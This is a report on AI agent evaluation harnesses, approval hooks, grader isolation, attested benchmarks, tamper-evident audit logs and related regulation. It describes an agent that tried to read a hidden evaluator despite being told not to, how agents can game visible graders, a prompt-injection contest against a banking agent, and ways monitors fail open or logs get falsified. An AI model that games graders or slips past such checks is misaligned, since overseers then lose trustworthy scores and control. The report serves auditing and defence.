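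Other hooks record the transcript, stop an agent that exceeds a limit, or run code just before scoring. Inspect, an open-source test harness, supports all of these. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs. It has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* states that the institute released Inspect publicly in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of advanced models.

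UK AISI's *Hooks* lists events at several levels, from a whole run down to a single model call. Most hooks only supply information. For example, a hook at the end of each sample (Inspect's term for one test item) can copy the scores to another system. The two exceptions are a hook that runs before each model call and can change the messages, tools and settings sent to the model, and a hook that can replace the key for the model service.

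Inspect automatically loads the hooks that installed packages register. A researcher who installs a package for its tasks could also get a hook that changes the model's input, so the list of installed packages is part of the test setup.

If a hook crashes, Inspect logs a warning and continues, so its hooks fail open, like CrewAI's. The exception is an error that signals an exceeded limit, which Inspect allows to take effect. If a hook that tracks spending crashes for any other reason, the run continues without the spending limit. Administrators can list required hooks, and Inspect won't start if one is missing, but it checks only at startup and wouldn't catch a hook that fails later.

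Hooks can also damage the record. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.hooks* warns that a hook must not edit the task description it receives, because Inspect later writes the same data into the log header. All samples share one copy of each hook, so a monitor that counts suspicious actions has to keep a separate count for each sample, or it will mix up samples that run at the same time.

### Approval policies

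Inspect handles checks on tool calls separately from hooks. In UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a policy is an ordered list of approvers, each responsible for certain tools. An approver can be a person, a program or a model. In one example, a person reviews shell and Python commands while an automatic approver accepts everything else.

| Decision | When Inspect runs the tool | When the agent runs its own tools |
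|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs | The agent receives the call and runs it |
| Modify | The tool runs with new arguments | The agent receives the new arguments |
| Reject | Inspect tells the model why and handles other calls separately | Inspect discards every call in the response and asks the model to try again |
| Escalate | The next approver decides | The next approver decides |
| Terminate | The sample ends | The sample ends |

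Inspect's approval policies mostly fail closed. While a policy is active, Inspect rejects any call that no approver covers. It also rejects a call if the code that displays it for review crashes, so a reviewer never has to judge a call from a substitute display. For tools that Inspect runs itself, the arguments used have to match the ones the approver accepted.

The last column of the table covers complete agents such as Codex, which Inspect can test by routing their model traffic through its own software. In one Codex mode, the model writes a script that calls tools. Inspect reviews the request to run the script, but no policy reviews the calls the script makes to tools on the host machine. These calls can run only if a developer relaxes a default setting. Zheng and colleagues described a similar gap in checks on ordinary shell scripts.

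### Sandboxes and logs

Tests often let a model run code, so Inspect can confine that code to a sandbox. The options UK AISI lists include virtual machines and containers. Containers are a lighter form of isolation and share the host's kernel. UK AISI recommends choosing a sandbox based on the risk of each evaluation. The choice can also affect the score, since an agent without network access may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

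Inspect's logs contain the transcript, the scores and the approval policies. If someone retries an evaluation from its log, Inspect restores the saved policies. Recording the policies is useful because the person running an evaluation can override the task author's policy, so two people may run the same task under different rules.

For agents that run their own tools, the log records what Inspect permitted, which may differ from what the agent did. If a model proposes two calls and Inspect approves the first and rejects the second, neither runs, but the log still contains an approval for the first. The log also omits decisions by the automatic approver. An auditor who counted approvals could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many actions an agent took.

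### How the harness changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Its creator, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests every model with the same simple harness so that the scores are comparable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this harness lowered the scores of the company's models.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

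OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's methods for keeping reasoning and shortening conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

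The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Across all six effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapter. It scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model, presumably from an adapter.

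| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points in the standard harness but trails it by about two in the other column.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness and, to a small extent, the reasoning effort.

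The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do in its maker's products. Someone testing for dangerous abilities would need results from the adapter as well, because a harness that doesn't preserve the model's plans could make the model appear safer than it is.

A harness built for particular tasks can also produce high scores that don't carry over to other tasks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's two settings avoid this problem because they contain no knowledge of the games. However, they make the run harder to audit, since the adapter carries reasoning from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

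### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The grader's code needs protection from the agent as well. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrias, a plugin that lets a coding agent improve a program over many rounds. In each round, the agent writes a new version, a separate evaluator scores it, and the results determine which versions the agent builds on later. If the agent can read the evaluator's test cases, it may write a program that scores higher on those cases but does no better on new ones.

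EvoTrias uses up to three protections. The agent's instructions prohibit it from reading the evaluator. Where the benchmark allows, the evaluator runs as an isolated service. A hook checks every tool call before it runs, blocks attempts to read the evaluator's code, and limits which shell commands the agent can use. EvoTrias also takes each score directly from the evaluator's result file, so the agent can't report its own score.

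The hook layer was useful in practice. Ai and colleagues reproduce a log in which an agent tried to open the evaluator's code even though its instructions prohibited it. The hook blocked the attempt and returned the reason to the agent.

They ran three systems on a signal-processing task with the evaluator's code either visible or hidden. They then tested the resulting programs on new signals of the same kind and on signals of a different kind. The figures below are averages across the systems, calculated from the paper's scores.

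| Test cases | Evaluator visible | Evaluator hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.795 | 0.702 | 0.093 |
| New, same kind | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.052 |
| New, different kind | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.009 |

Nearly all the advantage of seeing the evaluator disappeared on the most unfamiliar signals. One system kept a gain of 0.066 there, perhaps because the code also helped it understand the task, while the other two did slightly worse than with the evaluator hidden. Each setting had only three runs. On a second task, which has a single fixed problem, seeing the evaluator changed scores by less than 1%. The experiment compared full access with all the protections together, so the hooks' separate contribution is unknown.

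### When the faulty handler is a safety check

Several pieces of code, called handlers, can respond to the same event in EvoTrias. If one crashes, EvoTrias logs the error, skips that handler and runs the others. Ai and colleagues chose this so that one faulty rule couldn't disable the whole layer.

If the handler that protects the evaluator crashes, the same design fails open. The remaining rules may not cover the agent's attempt to read the evaluator, and EvoTrias passes uncovered calls to the coding agent's normal permission system, which would allow the read if its settings were permissive. In benchmarks that use an isolated service, that service would still protect the evaluator. In other benchmarks, the instruction would be the only remaining protection.

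If processing an event takes too long, EvoTrias logs the timeout and runs no handlers. Claude Code would then fall back on its normal permission process, so a timeout could remove every EvoTrias check from that call.

EvoTrias would be safer if it blocked the call when a permission handler crashes or times out, and continued to skip failed handlers that only keep records. Some attempts would fail as a result, but the agent could repeat them. The current logs at least let a researcher find the affected runs afterwards and discard their scores. Inspect already makes a similar distinction, since its hooks mostly fail open while its approval system rejects calls that it can't display or match to an approver.

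### Running a benchmark in an enclave

Even if the grader is well protected, outsiders must take the evaluator's word that the published code produced the published score. Remote attestation could reduce this reliance. The evaluator would run the harness, tasks and grader in an enclave, and the attestation report would cover the score and the data as well as the code. If the tasks are secret, the evaluator could publish only their hash, which would show that two models received the same tasks.

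*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running benchmarks this way and describes a prototype that tested Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights. When the weights are also in the enclave, the report can identify the model. The model's owner can also keep the weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor can keep the tasks secret from the owner.

Most leading models run only on their providers' servers, so an enclave around the harness couldn't show which model a provider had run. AEGIS has the same limit. AEGIS also only relays text, so its short delays are weak evidence about the overhead of running a large model inside an enclave.

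A test harness is also much harder to review than AEGIS. Agent tests need sandboxes, tools and many software packages, and each of these either adds to the measured program or stays outside it. An attested harness can still contain a bad grader or a hook that fails open.

Attesting single runs doesn't prevent selective reporting. An evaluator could run a benchmark ten times and publish only the best score, and the attestation report for that run would still be valid. Registering each run in a public log before it starts would let outsiders see how many results are missing.

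### What an outside auditor would need

| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning effort and other settings | Effort alone moved GPT-6 Astra's standard score by 45 points |
| Harness code, version and active hooks | These determine what the model reads and remembers |
| Approval policy and sandbox | These determine which actions the agent could take |
| Tasks and grader, or hashes of them | The auditor can check that each model took the same test |
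| Full transcripts, with warnings and timeouts | A skipped safety check may invalidate a score |
| All attempted runs | One published score may be unusually high or low |

ARC Prize's testing policy provides for public harness code, model settings and replays of each ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize labels results by harness. Anyone can repeat the test on the public games, although the score may differ. Official scores come from a single run, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising result is more than chance. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning in the standard harness.

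The official scores come from semi-private games, which ARC Prize withholds to keep developers from training on them, so outsiders can't repeat those runs exactly. An independent academic panel reviews the testing policy but not every result. The policy also limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but the 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. An auditor would need to know which other rules ARC Prize changed for those runs, although the higher spending doesn't make the scores wrong.

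If a score matters to a safety decision, a trusted auditor could run the secret tasks several times under a confidentiality agreement. Running them from an ordinary customer account would make it harder for the provider to treat the test differently from normal traffic.

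## Signed decisions, audit logs and the standards that ask for them

Auditing an agent, in a test or in ordinary use, requires a record of which checks ran and what they decided. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), in which a policy service rules on each tool call before it runs and signs the decision. OAP connects to existing hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw, so a developer can add it without replacing the harness.

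A signature makes later changes to a decision detectable, but it can't show that the harness requested a decision every time the agent acted. Most audit logs can't show this either.

### From a tool call to a signed record

A passport in this scheme is a file that lists what one agent may do and within what limits. A registry issues and signs it. Suppose a shopping agent's passport allows charges of up to $100, and a prompt injection persuades the model to request a charge of $500:

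1. The model writes the tool call. Before running it, the harness calls its hook, which sends the tool's name and arguments to the policy service.
2. The service verifies the registry's signature and checks that the passport is active and covers payments.
3. It looks up the rules for payments, including how thoroughly the agent's owner must have proved their identity.
4. It compares $500 with the $100 limit and refuses the call.
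5. It signs a record of the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time, and returns the refusal to the hook.
6. The harness does not run the tool, and it can tell the user why. The service adds the record to its log.

The rules are comparisons and lists that use no language model, so the same request gets the same answer however persuasive the injected text was. If the passport has expired or no rule covers the action, the service refuses. The design also calls for a refusal if the service is unavailable, unless the operator has chosen to fail open. The specification includes a third answer, asking a person to approve, but the software does not yet implement it.

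In OAP, the registry signs the agent's permissions and the service signs the decision, but nobody signs the tool call when the model generates it. A router could therefore alter the call before the service makes its decision, a gap OAP shares with Google's signing plugin. The service also writes to its log after it replies, so a crash between the two steps could leave an allowed action with no log entry.

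### What the tests measured

The service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip from the customer's machine. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a Python process.

To test security, Uchibeke's company ran a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. It had five levels. Uchibeke compares the easiest with the hardest:

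| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy service | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

There are more successes than decisions because seven of the successes at the easiest level came before the company had fully connected the policy service.

The policy at the hardest level refused every transfer, regardless of who requested it. The 0% therefore shows only that the harness enforced 1,911 refusals. Showing that OAP can separate fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones would require a policy that allows some payments and a count of the legitimate payments it blocks. The three levels in between would be more informative, but the comparison gives no success rates for them. By subtraction, the service refused about 503 of 1,940 requests at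 those levels.

At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the service refused only five requests. So the 74.6% mostly measures how often people could persuade the model when the policy would allow the transfer. Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed.

### The assumption about the harness

OAP relies on the harness to call the hook before every tool call and follow its decision. Uchibeke acknowledges that someone who controls the harness can bypass the hook and suggests that trusted hardware could reduce this risk.

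Even a non-malicious harness can make a service designed to fail closed fail open. CrewAI ignores ordinary errors in hooks, so OAP's connection to CrewAI has to use the dedicated abort signal whenever the service is unreachable.

The service also checks each call separately, so ten charges of $90 would all pass a $100 limit. A draft of the next version tracks totals over time.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

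OAP stores its decisions in a hash chain, like the one Guan uses for streamed answers. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 1.

| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund $20 | 7 × 1 + 20 = 27 | 27 |
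| 2. Refund $35 | 7 × 27 + 35 = 224 | 24 |
| 3. Refund $15 | 7 × 24 + 15 = 183 | 83 |

If someone later changes the second refund to $30, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 219, so the hash should be 19, but the log contains 24. If the editor also changes the stored hash to 19, the third entry's hash is wrong, because 7 × 19 + 15 is 148 and the hash should be 48.

The editor could replace that hash too, which would make the whole log consistent again. An auditor could detect this only with a copy of the original last hash, 83, stored where the editor couldn't reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another design for authorising agents' actions, lets operators export the latest hash to outside storage for this reason. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

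The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a refund of $135 in the second entry would also give 24. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a different entry with the same hash is practically impossible.

### What the chain cannot detect

A chain protects only what someone has written into it. Suppose the company's bank also keeps a complete record of the refunds:

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of the last hash | Comparison with the bank's record |
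|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an amount but no hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changed an amount and recalculated the hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deleted the last entry | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The harness never logged a refund | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The harness logged a false amount from the start | Missed | Missed | Detected |

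In the last two cases the log is exactly as the harness wrote it, so no seal on the log can help. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified on all 28 records.

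Records can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and requested another, but saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records indicated that calls were missing.

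Reading a record carefully is a weak substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues tested whether three models could tell if records had been altered. Two detected 49% of the altered records, and the third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. A majority vote of human readers detected 37%.

### A second observer

Dai and colleagues then kept a separate ledger outside the harness. One part recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other recorded every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record shows which events are missing from that record and which were fabricated.

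In the most careful test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It reported no fabrications in the 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. In an earlier test, the rules chosen in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the number fell to one only after the researchers added exemptions. A company that applies the method to a new log format will probably need to tune the rules.

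The ledger's traffic record and its record of programs can reveal different kinds of falsification. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failing test result to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the traffic record contained the same false result. The record of programs included the test's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. Kernel-level records, like those guardscope uses to measure coverage, could provide the same kind of evidence.

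The second observer helps only if the harness can't write to its records, and someone who controls both sets of records can falsify both. The model provider's stored copies offer a further check, because the company can't edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 stored copies for one set of runs, and each matched their ledger exactly. The tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer and messier work may be harder to reconcile. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

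### Questions for an audit of a monitor

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The auditor also has to set the rule for deciding whether the claim holds before looking at the records.

Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every email that the mail gateway delivered with an approval. If part of the server's log is lost, the correct verdict may be that the claim is undecidable.

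The claim that a guardrail checks every tool call needs the same treatment. An auditor would have at least five questions about the guardrail itself:

| Question | Evidence | A weakness to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Hashes of the code, settings and policy for each run | A genuine signature on a malicious release, as LiteLLM had in October |
| Who could change it? | Every account with rights over the code, hooks, settings or releases | An owner who can override the approval rules |
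| Who was told of changes? | Alerts with the old and new settings, sent outside the team that made the change | Alerts that the same administrator can switch off |
| Where are the records? | The writer, location and deletion rights for each log | One group controlling both the monitor and its logs |
| What happens when it fails? | Results of deliberately stopping the check, and counts of errors and timeouts | A harness that ignores the error and continues |

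An auditor could answer few of these questions from OAP's signed records. They contain the service's decisions, but the fields Uchibeke lists don't include the harness's version. They also couldn't show that someone had removed the hook for an afternoon. To detect that, the auditor, like guardscope, would need an independent record of the agent's actions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules on logging, oversight and security cover only high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so many coding agents will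 probably fall outside these rules.

*Article 12*, in the current wording on the European Commission's website, requires that a system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify who must write the logs or require them to be tamper-evident. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, were still awaiting final approval when Zhao checked in September.

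The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A pause button that lets a parallel action finish, as one did in Khan's tests, would be hard to reconcile with the article in a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. Middleware that forms part of such a system seems to be covered, because an attacker who controls it can change all three. However, the article's examples of AI-specific attacks concern training data, models, deceptive inputs and confidentiality, and it doesn't mention the monitor as a target.

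Under the 2026 regulation, companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a company that builds an open-source gateway or guardrail into its system has to obtain the evidence itself.

### NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asked the public how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation, but it set no requirements. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST continued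 the work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, addresses the monitoring layer more directly. Its ten voluntary practices include validating and securing the monitors, and collecting and retaining evidence. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

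Other NIST drafts are less specific about monitors. NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of agent attacks and countermeasures on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. According to Zhao, NIST's draft templates for public AI documentation cover only datasets and models, so a company has no standard field for describing an approval gate.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the action an agent requested but not its arguments. An auditor could learn that the agent sent an email but not who received it.

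OWASP, a nonprofit community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications as professional guidance with no legal force. Zhao cites its entry on tool misuse as a call to include the missing arguments in logs. Uchibeke's summary of the list also includes identity and privilege abuse and supply-chain risks. The supply-chain entry is the most relevant to compromised middleware, and Uchibeke says OAP covers it only partly.

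| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the monitoring layer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 12 | Law, not yet applicable | It requires logs of the AI system but doesn't say how to protect them |
| EU Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | It covers the tools people use to oversee and stop the system |
| EU Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Probably, if the middleware is part of a high-risk system |
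| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Consultation closed in April | It asks about logs and authorisation, not the monitor's own security |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Yes, explicitly |
| OWASP list | Professional guidance | Partly, through tool misuse and supply-chain risks |

### Objections to keeping more logs

A complete log of an agent's work may contain customers' messages, medical details or every request an employee has made, so keeping it can conflict with people's privacy. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the EU rule that providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use these systems.

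Auditors often don't need the full text. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. In the email example, the gateway keeps the recipient and a hash of the attachment, so an auditor can match the email with its approval without reading the attachment.

The design in *aiAuthZ* also allows deletion. It encrypts sensitive content and computes the chain from hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and keeps the hashes, so the chain still verifies. Some information about the person's activity remains, and a plain hash may not hide a short value such as a phone number. Anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match, so the system would need to mix in a secret value before hashing.

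Logs that contain credentials, as LiteLLM's guardrail logs did, also attract thieves. A second observer that copies all model traffic creates another target. The best protection is to remove credentials before writing anything to disk and to give incident investigators only the access they need. Storing only hashes would reduce the risk further, but an auditor who found a mismatch couldn't read what the harness had left out.

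The added time and storage seem manageable. At 53 milliseconds per decision, OAP would add about 11 seconds to a run with 200 tool calls, plus network delays. Liu and colleagues' client-side log of router traffic took up little space. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, but the ratio was only 1.08 without the repeated copies from two harnesses that rewrote their whole log at every step.

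People have limited attention, and asking them to approve every action encourages them to click by reflex, as they do with workspace trust prompts. Zhao suggests that they instead approve a defined batch, such as three named documents for one recipient. The approval server records the batch's limits so that an auditor can later check whether each email stayed within them.
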